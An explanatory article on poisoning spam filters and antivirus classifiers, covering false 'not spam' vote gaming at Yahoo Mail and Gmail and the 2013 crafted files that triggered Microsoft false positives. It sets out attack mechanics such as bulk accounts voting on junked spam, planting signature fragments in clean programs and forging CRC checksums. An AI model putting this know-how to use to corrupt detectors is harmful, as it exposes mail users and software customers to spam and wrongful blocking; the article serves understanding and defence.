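# Poisoning of spam filters and malware classifiers through false user reports and planted samples

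## How user reports and shared malware samples become training labels

Poisoning means corrupting the data or labels that a detection system learns from so that it later makes wrong decisions. Spam filters and antivirus products are unusually open to it because the public supplies part of what they learn from. Anyone with a mail account can report a message as spam or mark a message in the junk folder as "not spam". Anyone with a web browser can upload a file to VirusTotal, a Google-owned service that scans files with many companies' antivirus products and shares the results with those companies. People have tried to abuse both channels. Spammers falsely marked messages as "not spam" in Yahoo Mail and Gmail, and Microsoft disclosed in 2013 that somebody was feeding its antivirus systems files made to mislead them.

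A spam filter or malware detector is usually built around a classifier, a program that sorts items into classes, such as spam and legitimate mail or malicious and clean files. To train one, engineers supply many past examples, each labelled with its class, and an algorithm adjusts the program until its answers match the labels as closely as possible. The algorithm has no other way to determine the right class, so if enough people have labelled a pill advertisement as legitimate, its wording and sender become signs of legitimate mail.

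### A message in a webmail service

A large webmail service first checks a message's sender against blocklists of internet addresses and domains with a bad record, and it either sends mail from them to the junk folder or blocks it. A classifier then scores the remaining messages on their content and technical details, and the score determines whether each one goes to the inbox or the junk folder. A user who disagrees can click "report spam" in the inbox or "not spam" in the junk folder. The click labels the message, and the provider can add the message and its label to the examples for the next round of training. The economists Justin Rao and David Reiley say in *The Economics of Spam* (2012) that at Yahoo Mail this could happen on the same day.

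*The War Against Spam*, a short paper by Google engineers Taylor, Fingal and Aberdeen, describes how Gmail used spam reports in about 2007. Gmail counted the spam and legitimate messages from each source, such as an IP address or a domain, based on the filter's automatic decisions and users' clicks on the "spam" and "not spam" buttons. It used these counts to calculate a reputation score for the source, and sent mail from sources with very low scores straight to junk. A learning algorithm separately derived new filtering rules from labelled messages, so one click could affect both the sender's counts and the rules.

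Google (2007) told Gmail users that their reports also shaped a personal filter, which overrode the system-wide one where appropriate. It said that once many people had marked a particular message, the system "starts blocking similar emails pretty quickly".

Gmail still uses user reports to filter spam. Kumaran (2022), in *Understanding Gmail's spam filters*, describes the service as machine learning "powered by user feedback". Wen (2024), in *Email scams surge over the holiday*, reports that Gmail has more than 2.5 billion users and that a large language model, which Google trained on phishing, malware and spam, now reviews 1,000 times more user-reported spam each day than before. According to Google's *Email sender guidelines FAQ*, Gmail calculates each bulk sender's spam-report rate daily; a rate above 0.1 percent hurts delivery, and a rate of 0.3 percent or more hurts it further. For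 a mailing of 5,000 messages that all reach inboxes, 0.3 percent is 15 reports.

Providers rely on user votes partly because no staff could label many millions of messages a day. Taylor and colleagues define spam as anything the user does not want, and by that definition only the user can say whether a message is spam. Providers also need labels quickly, because the source and content of spam can change by the hour in a determined campaign.

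Votes are scarce, though. Many users seldom press either button, and those who do mark only the filter's mistakes, so engineers have to guess which unmarked messages the filter classified correctly. Taylor and colleagues consider a new spam campaign that fewer than half of the recipients report. If the provider treated unreported messages as legitimate, it would train on most copies of the spam with the wrong label. The shortage is worse in the junk folder, which many users hardly ever open, so a spammer whose accounts vote there has few honest votes to outweigh.

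Honest users also mislabel messages, or at least disagree about them. Cormack and Kołcz (2009), in *Spam Filter Evaluation with Imprecise Ground Truth*, cite error rates of 3 to 7 percent for people whom researchers had asked to classify messages. They suspect that labels from a "report spam" button may be worse, because every unreported message counts as legitimate. The best filters, given accurate labels, misclassify less than 0.5 percent of messages, so a filter can be much more accurate than the people whose labels train it.

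Part of that range comes from SpamOrHam, a website that showed volunteers random messages from a public collection. Visitors saw each message as both a picture and raw text, and pressed a button to label it spam, ham (legitimate mail) or not sure (Virus Bulletin, 2006). Cormack and Kołcz took 80,476 of these messages and drew two volunteers' labels at random for each. The two labels disagreed on 10 percent of the messages. The volunteers' labels differed from the collection compilers' more careful labels on 6.9 percent.

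Users' spam reports conflict partly because of carelessness and partly because of taste. *Improving Spam Filtering by Detecting Gray Mail* (Yih, McCann and Kołcz, 2007) uses "gray mail" for messages that one reasonable person would keep and another would call spam. *Personalized Spam Filtering for Gray Mail* (Chang, Yih and McCann) found that even an optimal filter does badly on such mail unless it accounts for individual preferences.

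The harm from noisy labels depends on the learning algorithm. Sculley and Cormack (2008), in *Filtering Email Spam in the Presence of Noisy User Feedback*, warned that noise could harm or even break filters that perform almost perfectly with accurate labels. Cormack and Kołcz found a milder effect and attributed part of the earlier result to errors in the labels used to score the filters. They trained a support vector machine, a standard type of classifier, on the volunteers' labels. Its average error was 5.4 percent with a setting that made it fit every label closely, and 0.85 percent with one that let it misfit some labels. These errors were measured against the combined judgement of all the filters in the test, which may understate them somewhat. Letting a filter misfit some labels protects it well against scattered mistakes, but less obviously against people who all mislabel the same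 campaign on purpose, since their errors do not cancel out.

### A file at an antivirus company

An antivirus company, or vendor, collects files from its customers and from the rest of the industry. Customers' machines send it suspicious files along with telemetry, which is data that the installed software reports back, such as how common a file is. Industry sources include VirusTotal. VirusTotal's *How it works* explains that any user can submit a file through the web page or by an automated script, and that the service inspects submissions with more than 70 scanners and blocklists. The submitter sees each scanner's verdict of malicious or clean, often with the name of a malware family. The results also go to the companies behind the scanners, "who use results to improve their own systems". Paying customers and antivirus partners can obtain the files themselves. VirusTotal (2016) announced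 that a scanning company must put its own scanner on the public page before it can receive the other vendors' results.

Dennis Batchelder and Hong Jia of Microsoft have laid out what their company did with a file after that. The pipeline in Batchelder and Jia (2013), in *Immunity from antimalware automation attacks*, runs as follows:

1. Collection. Samples arrive from customers and from other companies, some automatically and some on request.
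2. Analysis. Software examines the file without running it, and also runs it to observe its behaviour. It looks up other vendors' verdicts on the same file and applies patterns that human analysts have supplied.
3. Classification. An automatic step combines the analysis with the file's reputation, then assigns a verdict and a family.
4. Signature generation. For a malicious file, the system picks the best-fitting type of signature, a pattern that antivirus software matches against files in order to detect known malware.
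5. Release and monitoring. The signature goes out to customers, and Microsoft watches the telemetry that comes back for false positives, here meaning legitimate files that the product wrongly flags as malware.

People in this sequence mainly write patterns. Batchelder and Jia say the rest is automated because the volume of malware is high and each piece has a short life. An analyst who spent days on one sample would produce a signature for something that attackers had already replaced. Microsoft had safeguards against its own errors, including a validation stage for new signatures and large lists of known clean files. But Batchelder and Jia had come to doubt the underlying assumption that the incoming samples came from real infections and that the telemetry was true.

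The pipeline also has a loop. VirusTotal updates its scanners as vendors distribute new signatures, so one vendor's new detection, even a mistaken one, soon appears as a verdict that other vendors can read and feed into their own second step. In the extreme case, called verdict copying, a vendor flags a file because others do, without analyzing it. Researchers and journalists have tried to test how often this happens.

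### Poisoning, evasion and the taxonomy of attacks

Most attempts to get past a filter are evasion, which means disguising one message or file so that an unchanged detector misses it. A spammer who evades a filter by misspelling the name of a drug has to do it again for the next message. Poisoning changes the detector, which can then miss even messages that the attacker has not disguised.

The standard vocabulary comes from a group at the University of California, Berkeley. Barreno, Nelson and colleagues (2010), in *The security of machine learning*, sort attacks along three axes:

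- Influence. A causative attack affects learning through control over training data. An exploratory attack exploits the errors of a finished classifier and leaves training alone.
- Security violation. An integrity attack gets harmful items through (false negatives). An availability attack gets harmless items blocked (false positives).
- Specificity. A targeted attack concerns one particular item, such as a single message; an indiscriminate one concerns a broad class.

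Poisoning is a causative attack, and evasion is an exploratory attack on integrity. In one example of a causative integrity attack, a spammer plans to send the pitch "What watch do you want? Really, buy it now!" He first sends innocent mail with the same words in another order: "Watch what you buy now! Do you really want it?" A filter that only checks which words occur cannot tell the two apart. Once it has trained on the innocent version as legitimate mail, the pitch has a better chance of getting through. The filter has to retrain before the campaign begins, and the attack works less well if the pitch needs a word like "Viagra" that already strongly indicates spam.

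In an availability attack on a spam filter, the attacker can mix ordinary words into obvious spam so that the filter learns to associate those words with spam and starts sending normal mail to the junk folder. A false "not spam" vote on spam is a causative integrity attack. A file crafted to provoke a wrong verdict, rather than to run as a useful program or working malware, can serve an availability attack if it leads to a signature that also matches clean software.

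In theory the share of bad data that an attacker needs can be small. Barreno and colleagues cite a theorem by Kearns and Li from 1993. Let ε be the highest error rate at which the learner still counts as successful, and β the fraction of training examples over which the attacker has arbitrary control. In general the attacker can prevent success if

β ≥ ε / (1 + ε).

For a target of 1 percent error, the threshold is 0.99 percent of the examples. This is a worst-case result for an attacker with complete freedom, and it predicts little about any particular filter. Someone with a few thousand accounts at a service of Gmail's size controls far less than 1 percent of all votes, but might control most of the "not spam" votes on one campaign.

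### Trained models and automatic signatures

Retraining a statistical model of the kind used in spam filters sets numerical weights for a very large number of features, using all the examples at once, so one false label among a million normally changes very little. A signature generator, by contrast, can work from a single file, and the pattern it produces flags whatever matches. A single false sample may therefore be enough to block a clean program for every customer who receives the update. Gmail's sender reputation was a third mechanism, a running count, although Taylor and colleagues viewed it as a simple form of learning.

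False data can also mislead signature generators, which write blocking rules rather than adjust statistical weights. One example in Barreno and colleagues' survey of learning systems is Autograph, an experimental system that generated rules to block computer worms. Autograph first identified infected machines by their habit of scanning the network, then derived rules from the traffic those machines sent. Chung and Mok showed how an attacker could exploit this. Their attacking machine scanned the network so that Autograph would classify it as infected, then sent traffic that imitated legitimate requests to a chosen service. Autograph responded with rules that blocked legitimate users of that service.

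An outsider who sees spam reach the inbox, or a clean file go into quarantine, usually cannot tell which mechanism has changed. When a company says an attack "worked", it may mean that the attack corrupted a trained classifier, skewed a sender's tally or produced a single bad signature.

### What an outsider can reach

A low-access contributor is someone who can submit data or reports only through a public channel, with no access to the model, the code or the training process. They cannot choose how much weight a provider gives to a vote, set the date of the next retraining or delete other people's submissions. They can test the result more easily. Spammers regularly checked whether their messages got through, according to Taylor and colleagues, and Gmail declined to sort the junk folder by how spam-like each message looked because the order would have helped spammers, even though it would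 also have helped honest users find the filter's mistakes. VirusTotal's purpose is to provide immediate feedback from dozens of scanners.

Attackers can also obtain accounts in large numbers. Spammers were already creating Gmail accounts by the thousand in 2007. They got past the sign-up page's CAPTCHA, a puzzle meant to stop automated registration, by passing the puzzles to people who solved them for pay or without knowing what they were for.

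An outsider has more control over training labels through user reports than through shared malware samples. A user who votes on a message labels it directly, so a spammer with his own accounts can write a message, send it to them and mark it "not spam". He then supplies both the message and its label, and the provider can only decide how much to trust him. Someone who uploads a file controls only the file, and its label comes from the vendors' analysis. VirusTotal's users can also vote on whether a file is harmful, but Batchelder and Jia list no such votes among the inputs to Microsoft's classification.

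Barreno and colleagues note that it is sometimes safe to assume an attacker cannot choose the labels, for instance when people label the training data carefully by hand. Automatic labelling weakens that assumption, because an uploader who has learned what triggers a scanner's alarm can add it to a harmless file so that vendors falsely label the file as malware.

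## False "not spam" votes recorded by Yahoo Mail and Gmail

The most detailed evidence that spammers vote on their own mail comes from Yahoo Mail. In *Spam or ham?* (2011), Ramachandran, Dasgupta and colleagues examined four months of votes at a large webmail provider and detected 1.1 million accounts that appeared to be casting false "not spam" votes on spam, a practice they named vote gaming. Rao and Reiley identify the provider as Yahoo Mail and the year as 2009. In 2018, Google disclosed similar attempts on Gmail in much less detail.

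Anirudh Ramachandran's doctoral dissertation, *Mitigating spam using network-level features* (2011), also covers vote gaming. It reports that 90 percent of email was spam at the time, and that botnets sent over 90 percent of that spam. A botnet is a network of hijacked computers, or bots, under a criminal's control. When providers tried to block the IP addresses of these machines, spammers probed the blocklists, sent mail from hijacked address space, and voted their own messages "not spam".

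### How false votes keep a sending address open

Hearn (2014), in *Modern anti-spam and E2E crypto*, explains how votes affected a sender's reputation at Gmail, where he had worked on the abuse team for about four and a half years. Gmail gave each sender a score from 0 to 100. A score of 70 meant Gmail considered about 30 percent of the sender's mail to be spam. The score was a moving average that weighted users' clicks much more heavily than the filter's own decisions, so that users could correct the filter's mistakes. Gmail treated a message left unmarked in the inbox as an implicit "not spam" report.

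To exploit a system like this, a spammer first acquires many mail accounts at the service he wants to reach. He sends his campaign to real recipients and includes his own accounts among the addresses. Some recipients complain, the sender's record gets worse, and the filter starts putting copies in the junk folder. Bots then log in to the spammer's accounts and click "not spam" on the junked copies, which the provider records as legitimate. According to Ramachandran and colleagues, the spammer's IP addresses can then keep sending for longer.

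A spammer might need relatively few accounts to do this. Suppose he mails 100,000 people from one new IP address, and 1 percent of them click "report spam", producing 1,000 complaints. He then sends the message to 2,000 accounts of his own, where it lands in junk, and votes "not spam" from each. The false votes outnumber the honest ones two to one, even though he controls only about 2 percent of the mailboxes that received the message.

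The effect on the score depends on how much weight the provider gives each click. Suppose the first 100,000 copies all reached inboxes, each of the 99,000 unmarked copies counts once in the sender's favour, and each click counts 100 times as much. The complaints alone would lower the score to about 50, and the false votes would raise it to about 75. If each click counted 1,000 times as much, the complaints would lower the score to 9 and the false votes would raise it to 68. A provider that gives clicks more weight can therefore stop an ordinary spammer faster, but it also gives more help to a spammer who controls some of the users.

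The spammer can improve his odds by reusing the accounts. If he spreads the same 100,000 messages over ten IP addresses, each address draws only 100 complaints. His 2,000 accounts can vote for mail from all ten, so false votes outnumber complaints by twenty to one on each address. He has to send 20,000 copies to himself instead of 2,000. Hearn mentions sending these copies as a real burden of the attack, since Gmail could read the messages and a spammer could not report mail that nobody had sent.

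The junk folder also helps the spammer. Once the filter starts sending a campaign there, most honest recipients no longer see it, so few votes on it come from accounts other than his.

Accounts were cheap to buy in bulk. In 2014, Hearn checked a Russian shop that sold Hotmail accounts for $10 per thousand and Gmail accounts for about ten times as much. The 2,000 accounts in the example would therefore cost $20 if they were Hotmail accounts and roughly $200 if they were Gmail accounts. Gmail accounts had cost about $25 per thousand when his team began to fight automated sign-ups. He thought it would be hard to push the price much higher, because large websites let suspicious users verify themselves by phone, and above a certain price it becomes worthwhile to buy SIM cards in bulk and discard the numbers.

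False votes could be worth paying for even if they delay a block only briefly. Gmail let mail from unknown senders through, because it could not otherwise learn whether they sent spam, and spammers tried to finish a campaign before their scores were updated. The first version of the scoring system recalculated reputations in batches and took hours to settle. Google replaced it with one that updated continuously. In Hearn's view, even a three-minute delay was long enough for spammers to stay ahead of the system.

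Gmail partly guarded against this by also calculating reputations for other features of a message, such as the domains in its links, and spreading a bad reputation from one feature to another. An unknown IP address that sent mail containing a link with a bad reputation acquired a bad reputation too. False votes on one batch of mail could therefore fail if the same link appeared in another batch that drew honest complaints. To avoid this, a spammer had to change every feature at once or protect all of them with false votes.

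### How the researchers found the accounts

Ramachandran and colleagues argue that the detection methods of the time could not find accounts that took part in vote gaming. *BotGraph* (Zhao, Xie and colleagues, 2009) illustrates what those methods looked for. It describes a system that Microsoft and university researchers built for Hotmail to find accounts that bots had created to send spam. Each account sent only a few messages and looked normal on its own, so the researchers looked for signs that many accounts belonged to the same operator.

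BotGraph first tracked a moving average of sign-ups from each IP address and flagged sudden increases. A single address seldom produces many new accounts, and even one that many people share produces them at a fairly steady rate. The sign-up check alone detected over 20 million bot accounts in two months.

For the remaining accounts, BotGraph compared logins. Hotmail limited how many messages an account could send in a day, so a spammer sending a lot of mail had to keep reusing his accounts. He also had many more accounts than infected computers, about 50 to one on an average day, and individual computers kept dropping out of the botnet. His accounts therefore logged in from the same changing set of machines. BotGraph linked two accounts if they had logged in from enough of the same IP addresses. It counted several shared addresses within one network as a single address, because ordinary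 customers of an internet provider may share those by chance.

Zhao and colleagues used random graph theory to explain why the links between accounts revealed the bots. If each pair of n accounts is linked at random with probability p, each account has about d = np links. The accounts form only small groups when d is less than 1, but once d is greater than 1, one giant group very probably appears and contains a substantial part of the accounts. Bot accounts shared enough addresses to form giant groups, while normal users usually could not form a group of more than 100. In two months of logs covering over 500 million users, BotGraph identified over 26 million bot accounts, with a false positive rate of 0.44 percent.

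BotGraph's design suggests why accounts that only vote could escape this kind of detector. Such an account sends no mail, so the daily sending limit does not force the spammer to use it repeatedly from different machines. It can log in occasionally from one computer and cast a few votes. It would then share too few addresses with other accounts for the login graph to connect them. Zhao and colleagues had already heard anecdotal reports of bot accounts that received and read mail to look more legitimate.

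The sign-up check would still work against new accounts, whatever the spammer later used them for, but not against accounts he had stolen, because their owners had signed up normally, perhaps years earlier.

Ramachandran and colleagues instead used clustering, which groups items by similarity without predefined groups. A single "not spam" vote doesn't show that an account is malicious, since anyone may find a wanted message in the junk folder, but a group of accounts that repeatedly vote alike is more suspicious. In the example with ten IP addresses, the attacker reuses accounts to keep the attack cheap, so 2,000 accounts all vote "not spam" on mail from the same ten obscure senders. Honest strangers might agree about one sender, for instance when a filter wrongly junks a popular newsletter, but they would seldom agree about ten unrelated ones.

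The method found 1.1 million "potentially compromised" accounts with a false positive rate of 0.17 percent. Ramachandran and colleagues judged it nearly ten times more effective than clustering methods other researchers had designed to catch bots that send spam from webmail accounts.

A false positive here is an honest account that the detector flags. The false positive rate normally means the share of all honest accounts that it flags, so the number of wrongly accused users depends on how many honest accounts the method examined. At 0.17 percent, the detector would wrongly flag 17,000 of 10 million honest accounts, or 170,000 of 100 million. If the 0.17 percent instead refers to the accounts on the final list, only about 1,900 of the 1.1 million are honest. Either way, large-scale vote gaming remains the best explanation of the result, unless the method examined several hundred million honest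 accounts, in which case false alarms could make up much of the list.

### What the 63 percent figure proves

Rao and Reiley also report that 63 percent of all "not spam" votes in the Yahoo data came from users who never voted "spam". This seems to point to fraud, because one might expect somebody who searches the junk folder for mistakes to report spam in the inbox as well.

But only 6 percent of users in a sample ever voted "spam". If the two habits were unrelated, people who never voted "spam" would have cast about 94 percent of the "not spam" votes, but they cast 63 percent. Those who did vote "spam" cast the other 37 percent, about nine times as many per person, assuming that the sample resembles the users who cast the votes. Honest users could produce this pattern without spammers, because only a minority of people look after their mailbox.

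Bots that only vote "not spam" could still account for a large part of the 63 percent. If many people hardly ever open the junk folder, as Taylor and colleagues observed at Gmail, then users who never report spam probably rescue few messages either. Estimating the bots' share would require knowing how often honest users who never report spam click "not spam". The percentage alone doesn't give that rate, because it counts any bots together with people who once rescued a legitimate message, such as a bank statement, from the junk folder.

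The clusters are the main evidence of vote gaming at Yahoo because they depend on which accounts acted together. The 63 percent adds little to that evidence. Millions of people who each rescue one legitimate message from the spam folder would also raise that figure, but they would not form groups that vote for the same set of unrelated senders.

The number of accounts also does not measure the damage, because an account on the list of 1.1 million may have voted for a campaign that Yahoo blocked anyway. Ramachandran and colleagues explain that false votes cause the provider to label spam as legitimate, which gives spammers' addresses more time before they are blocked. Measuring that extra time would require comparing how long addresses that received false votes stayed unblocked with how long similar addresses without such votes did.

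### Stolen accounts or created ones

Published sources disagree about where the voting accounts came from. Ramachandran and colleagues write that spammers used bots to control "compromised" accounts, a word that normally means a criminal has taken over someone else's account. Rao and Reiley say that spammers created most of the accounts themselves.

Evidence from other providers fits Rao and Reiley's version better for 2009. Zhao and colleagues describe attackers who had been signing up millions of accounts at Hotmail, Yahoo, Gmail and AOL since 2007, after finding ways around CAPTCHAs. Hearn dates the large-scale theft of Gmail accounts to around mid-2010, when Google had made older methods unprofitable and some spammers turned to stolen passwords. Yahoo may have had a different history, and a spammer could use both stolen accounts and newly created ones. Ramachandran and colleagues may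 also have used "compromised" loosely, for any account that a bot controls.

A spammer who creates accounts to vote is a low-access contributor in the strict sense, because he uses only a sign-up page and a button that are open to everyone. A spammer who votes through stolen accounts has to break into them first, but he gains the advantage of accounts that have years of normal activity and may still be used by their owners. If the provider closes a stolen account, it punishes the owner.

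### The attempts on Gmail

Hearn gave the earlier account of Gmail. He pointed out that free mail services have a built-in weakness, because spammers can open accounts and mark their own mail as "not spam". He called this a Sybil attack, in which one party poses as many, and added, "This is not a theoretical problem." He had left Google in January 2014, so he was presumably describing something from before then. He was recalling what he knew directly, but he gave no dates, numbers or names of campaigns.

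Google researcher Elie Bursztein (2018) wrote in *Attacks against machine learning* that Google regularly saw some of the most advanced spammer groups reporting massive amounts of spam as "not spam". He used this as his example of model skewing, his term for polluting training data to move a classifier's boundary in the attacker's favour. Between the end of November 2017 and early 2018, Google counted "at least four malicious large-scale attempts to skew our classifier".

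Bursztein did not say how many votes or accounts the four attempts involved. He called them attempts and did not say whether any changed what reached people's inboxes. He attributed such attacks to spammer groups without naming any, and it is unclear whether one group or several made the four attempts. His post was a general overview, based on a talk at the RSA security conference, and deliberately left out technical detail.

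A sudden rise in "not spam" votes can have an innocent cause. If Gmail's filter wrongly sent a popular mailing to junk, thousands of honest users might mark it "not spam" on the same day. Google could distinguish this from an attack by checking what the messages contained and which accounts had voted, and Bursztein's use of "malicious" implies that somebody had done so. Outsiders cannot verify this, whereas the Yahoo study at least reports a detection method and an error rate.

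The count of four also includes only the attempts that Google noticed. A large burst of votes is easy to see, but Google would be less likely to notice the same number cast slowly over several months through accounts that also behaved normally. There may have been more than four attempts, and those Google missed would be the most likely to have worked.

### What false votes could change inside Gmail

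Gmail's filter, which Bursztein called "our classifier", had several parts that used votes in different ways. In a separate message on the same mailing list, *Google End-to-End plans on using key directories with a CT-like verification protocol*, Hearn (2014) estimated that the reputations of IP addresses and link domains could catch perhaps 90 percent of spam or more, and said that analysing the text caught comparatively little. So in the years he was describing, a false vote would have mattered mostly by changing the score of a sender or link. The spammer gained time for one address or domain, and had to start again when he replaced it.

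By 2018 Gmail combined a reputation system with a large linear classifier, a deep learning classifier and other components that Bursztein kept secret. A linear classifier gives each feature of a message a weight and adds up the weights, while a deep learning classifier passes the features through many layers of calculation. False votes in the training data for either classifier could help attackers more than a better score for one address would, because they could also affect mail from other senders that resembled the spam the attackers had voted for.

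Bursztein's description fits an attack on the trained classifiers, because he defined model skewing as a shift in a learned boundary. But the attackers did not need to know which part of the filter their votes influenced, and they may have cared only about their own addresses. The Yahoo study also leaves unclear which part of the filter the votes affected. Ramachandran and colleagues describe how spammers' IP addresses benefited, which suggests a reputation score or blocklist, whereas Rao and Reiley say that Yahoo could retrain its filter on votes the same day.

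### False complaints against legitimate senders

People can also abuse the "report spam" button in the opposite way, by reporting content they know is legitimate to get it blocked. Bursztein calls this feedback weaponization and says attackers use it to hurt competitors, take revenge and cover their tracks. In the previous section's terms, it is a causative availability attack.

Bursztein's examples come from outside email. In 2017 a group of 4chan message board users left thousands of one-star ratings on CNN's app in the Google and Apple app stores to lower its ranking. He also reproduced a post from a black-market forum that discussed how to "use Google" to take out a competitor. The post is weaker evidence than the ratings, which were a real and publicly visible attack, because it shows only that people were discussing the idea.

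Arguing against encryption that would stop providers from reading mail, Hearn warned that competitors could interfere with each other's mail by submitting false reports. With such encryption, users' own software would have to report whether each message was good or bad, and the provider could not check that the message existed. He said that Google already saw similar interference between competitors in AdWords, its advertising business, but he did not claim to have seen it in Gmail.

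In ordinary Gmail, 15 complaints about a mailing of 5,000 are enough to hurt its delivery. If Gmail counted every complaint in full, a rival could attack a newsletter of that size by subscribing 15 accounts and reporting each issue as spam. The accounts would cost about $1.50 at Hearn's 2014 prices. Gmail could defeat this by giving little weight to complaints from new or suspicious accounts, and Bursztein advises against punishing anyone based on user feedback alone.

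An attacker must receive a message before he can report it as spam. This is easy with a public newsletter but much harder with a company's invoices or private correspondence. A spammer who votes "not spam" does not have this problem, because he chooses who receives his messages.

Bursztein had seen "countless cases" in which attackers boosted legitimate content with fake approval, either to hide their other activity or to get Google to penalize an innocent owner. A wave of false "not spam" votes therefore does not prove that the sender cast them. For an obvious pill advertisement, the sender is still the most likely culprit, because he profits when it reaches the inbox. If a legitimate business's mailing attracts fake votes, they could come from the business, a marketing firm it hired, a spammer trying to make his accounts look normal, or a competitor who wants Google to penalize the business.

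## The crafted files that misled Microsoft's antivirus in 2013

The false samples sent to Microsoft had an effect that customers could see, unlike the false votes at Yahoo and Gmail. On 7 March 2013, Microsoft's antivirus began flagging three legitimate programs as malware. Jia and Batchelder (2013), in *Working together to defeat attacks against AV automation*, identify the programs as an installer for a Brother printer, an Epson service program and a small utility called file scout.

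The wrong detections affected hundreds of thousands of customers. Microsoft corrected them within eight hours and then investigated why its automated system had failed. Jia and Batchelder presented the answer at Virus Bulletin, a yearly antivirus industry conference, in Berlin that October. One day before the failure, Microsoft's systems had received hundreds of crafted clean files, harmless programs that somebody had altered so that automated systems would mistake them for malware.

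The evidence for an attack in 2013 is the crafted files, which contained fragments of detection patterns belonging to Microsoft and other vendors. Such fragments do not get into a printer installer by accident. A wrong detection alone is not evidence of an attack. In September 2011, Microsoft's antivirus mistook the Chrome browser for a known piece of malware and removed it from people's computers. Google's *Problems with Microsoft Security Essentials* (2011) told users how to restore the browser and did not mention an attacker.

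### How the false signature came about

Many signatures match a particular sequence of bytes taken from known malware. Vendors install their signatures on every customer's computer, so a skilled outsider can work out some of these sequences by studying the product or testing files against it. The attacker copied such sequences into legitimate Windows programs' resource sections, which hold icons, images and text. Batchelder and Jia showed a crafted copy of a printer company's file, in which a signature fragment replaced a run of empty bytes in the resource section.

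The attacker then uploaded the files to VirusTotal through Tor, a network that hides a user's internet address. Many vendors passed the files on and wrote signatures for them. None of the files had appeared on an ordinary customer's computer.

When the files reached Microsoft, its automated system treated them as obfuscated samples, meaning malware that disguises its own code. The mistake was plausible, since a file that contains a known malware pattern but otherwise looks harmless could be hiding something. The system then generated what Microsoft called a proactive signature, which can also catch files related to the original sample. It built the signature partly from sections that the attacker had left unchanged from the genuine program, so the signature matched that program too.

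Customers received a signature made from a crafted file, and that signature flagged the genuine program they already had, so they did not need to encounter the crafted file. Batchelder and Jia also list a false positive at a partner company "on copied signature", which suggests that the error spread to at least one other product.

Microsoft's lists of known clean files should have prevented this, but they may have lacked these three programs, or at least the versions customers had. Printer installers are numerous and easier to overlook than parts of Windows.

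Batchelder described the discovery to Reuters, which published his account in August 2015. Many customers had called to complain that the antivirus had quarantined printer code. It took him about six hours to work out that this code closely resembled a file Microsoft had previously ruled malicious. Reuters reported that somebody had "jammed a wad of bad code" into a legitimate file. The slides describe the additions more precisely, as fragments of detection patterns that left the files clean.

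The attacker was a contributor with little access, but he needed considerably more skill than a spammer who clicks "not spam", because he had to know or guess which patterns would trigger a scanner and which scanners other vendors trusted.

### The first wave and the second

Batchelder and Jia count about 300 crafted clean files in the first wave, which they date from 6 March to 12 April 2013. Microsoft's abstract lists only three wrong detections. If each came from a different crafted file, about one file in a hundred caused a known false positive at Microsoft. The low success rate hardly mattered to the attacker, because uploading more files took very little effort and one bad signature could reach every customer.

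The second wave began on 29 April and was still under way when Batchelder and Jia gave their talk. It consisted of about 2,000 junk files rather than altered copies of real programs. One had a nonsensical import table, the list of functions a program borrows from Windows or other software. The attacker again used Tor and VirusTotal and inserted fragments of signatures, this time to provoke detections by vendors that other companies trusted.

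These files also exploited a weakness in a different type of signature, which Microsoft called static. A static signature recognized a file by its checksum, a short number calculated from the file's contents. If two different files have the same checksum, they are said to collide, and a signature based only on that number matches both.

Microsoft's static signatures used a cyclic redundancy check, or CRC, a checksum designed to detect accidental transmission errors. The common 32-bit version has 2³², or about 4.3 billion, possible values. The calculation is simple enough to run backwards, so an attacker can work out four bytes to add to any file to give it the checksum he wants, without trying billions of files. A cryptographic hash such as SHA-1, which Microsoft's repaired signatures required, has no known shortcut of this kind for matching a given file.

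Batchelder and Jia showed two collisions. In one, a junk file matched the static signature for Simda, a trojan that Microsoft already detected. The attacker could have used such a file to test the signature. If he uploaded it and Microsoft's scanner labeled it Simda, he would know that the signature checked little beyond the number he had forged.

The other junk file collided with VisualBoyAdvance, a legitimate program for playing Game Boy games on a computer. If Microsoft's system classified the junk file as malicious and wrote a static signature for it, the signature would also match VisualBoyAdvance. Batchelder and Jia describe the result as "almost" a false positive, so Microsoft seems to have avoided a repeat of what happened in March.

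The second method was potentially more dangerous because an attacker could in principle choose which clean program would be falsely detected, by forging a file with the same checksum. With the first method, the false positive depended on which part of the crafted clean file Microsoft's generator happened to select. A vendor would also find the error harder to notice with the second method, because detecting a meaningless file looks harmless until somebody discovers that the signature also matches a clean program.

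### Were the files only probes?

Batchelder and Jia assumed that the attacker used the first wave to look for weaknesses in Microsoft's automation and the second to look for weaknesses in its signatures. If so, the attacker wanted to learn which samples vendors accept, how files travel between companies, whose verdicts count and what determines the type of signature. The false positives of 7 March would then have been a side effect of an experiment, but one that taught the attacker a great deal.

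The change of method supports this reading. The attacker began with altered programs, stopped in April, and came back 17 days later with files that tested something more specific. Most of this second wave makes little sense except as research, because junk files do nothing on a computer and normally only a vendor or tester would have one.

The first wave is harder to explain as curiosity. An attacker who only wanted to trace how samples spread could have written a harmless program of his own, which vendors could have flagged without affecting any customers. This attacker used programs that real customers had installed. He may have needed them to make the samples look credible, but he must at least have accepted the risk that vendors would block the originals, and he may have been testing whether they would.

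The third stage would have been a finished attack, which Batchelder and Jia describe under the heading "Future (weaponized)". The attacker would modify real malware so that its checksum matched that of a chosen clean file, add signature fragments from a vendor that the target trusted, and upload the result through Tor. The target would automatically write a signature for the malware, and that signature would remove the clean file from customers' computers.

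A vendor can learn to reject altered clean programs and meaningless files, since neither deserves a detection. Using working malware would avoid this defense, because the vendor would be right to call the sample malicious and every step before the signature would be correct.

Batchelder and Jia are somewhat inconsistent about how far the attacker had got. They opened the talk by warning that somebody was weaponizing antivirus products, and they list crafted files "moving from clean to junk to malicious files" among the things Microsoft had seen. But they give dates and counts only for the clean and junk files. For the malicious ones, they give a method and an expected result. The third stage is therefore best treated as a forecast, perhaps prompted by a few early samples.

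In its conference report, Virus Bulletin (2013) similarly described the talk as a call for vendors to share information and fix their systems before such attacks could cause significant damage. Hundreds of thousands of customers had already suffered some damage in March, but as far as anyone knew, no attacker had yet used this method to remove a program of his choice at a time of his choosing.

### What Microsoft's investigation found

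Microsoft searched for signs that somebody had already deliberately made its antivirus flag clean files. The team concentrated on static signatures from the three months before the talk, looking for small false positives that might have been an attacker's trial runs. It found six suspicious events but no conclusive evidence of an attack. The search could have missed attacks that used other types of signature or took place earlier in the year.

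The company also checked whether an attacker was falsifying its telemetry. Someone who could fake reports of how common or old a file was might make a crafted file look like a spreading threat, or make new malware look like an established program.

Because the crafted files had come through Tor, the team also monitored telemetry sent through Tor. Batchelder and Jia summed up the result as "Nothing found". About one in 100,000 of the computers reporting to Microsoft used Tor. Those computers seemed to be infected four times as often as others, but they sent junk telemetry at only a tenth of the usual rate.

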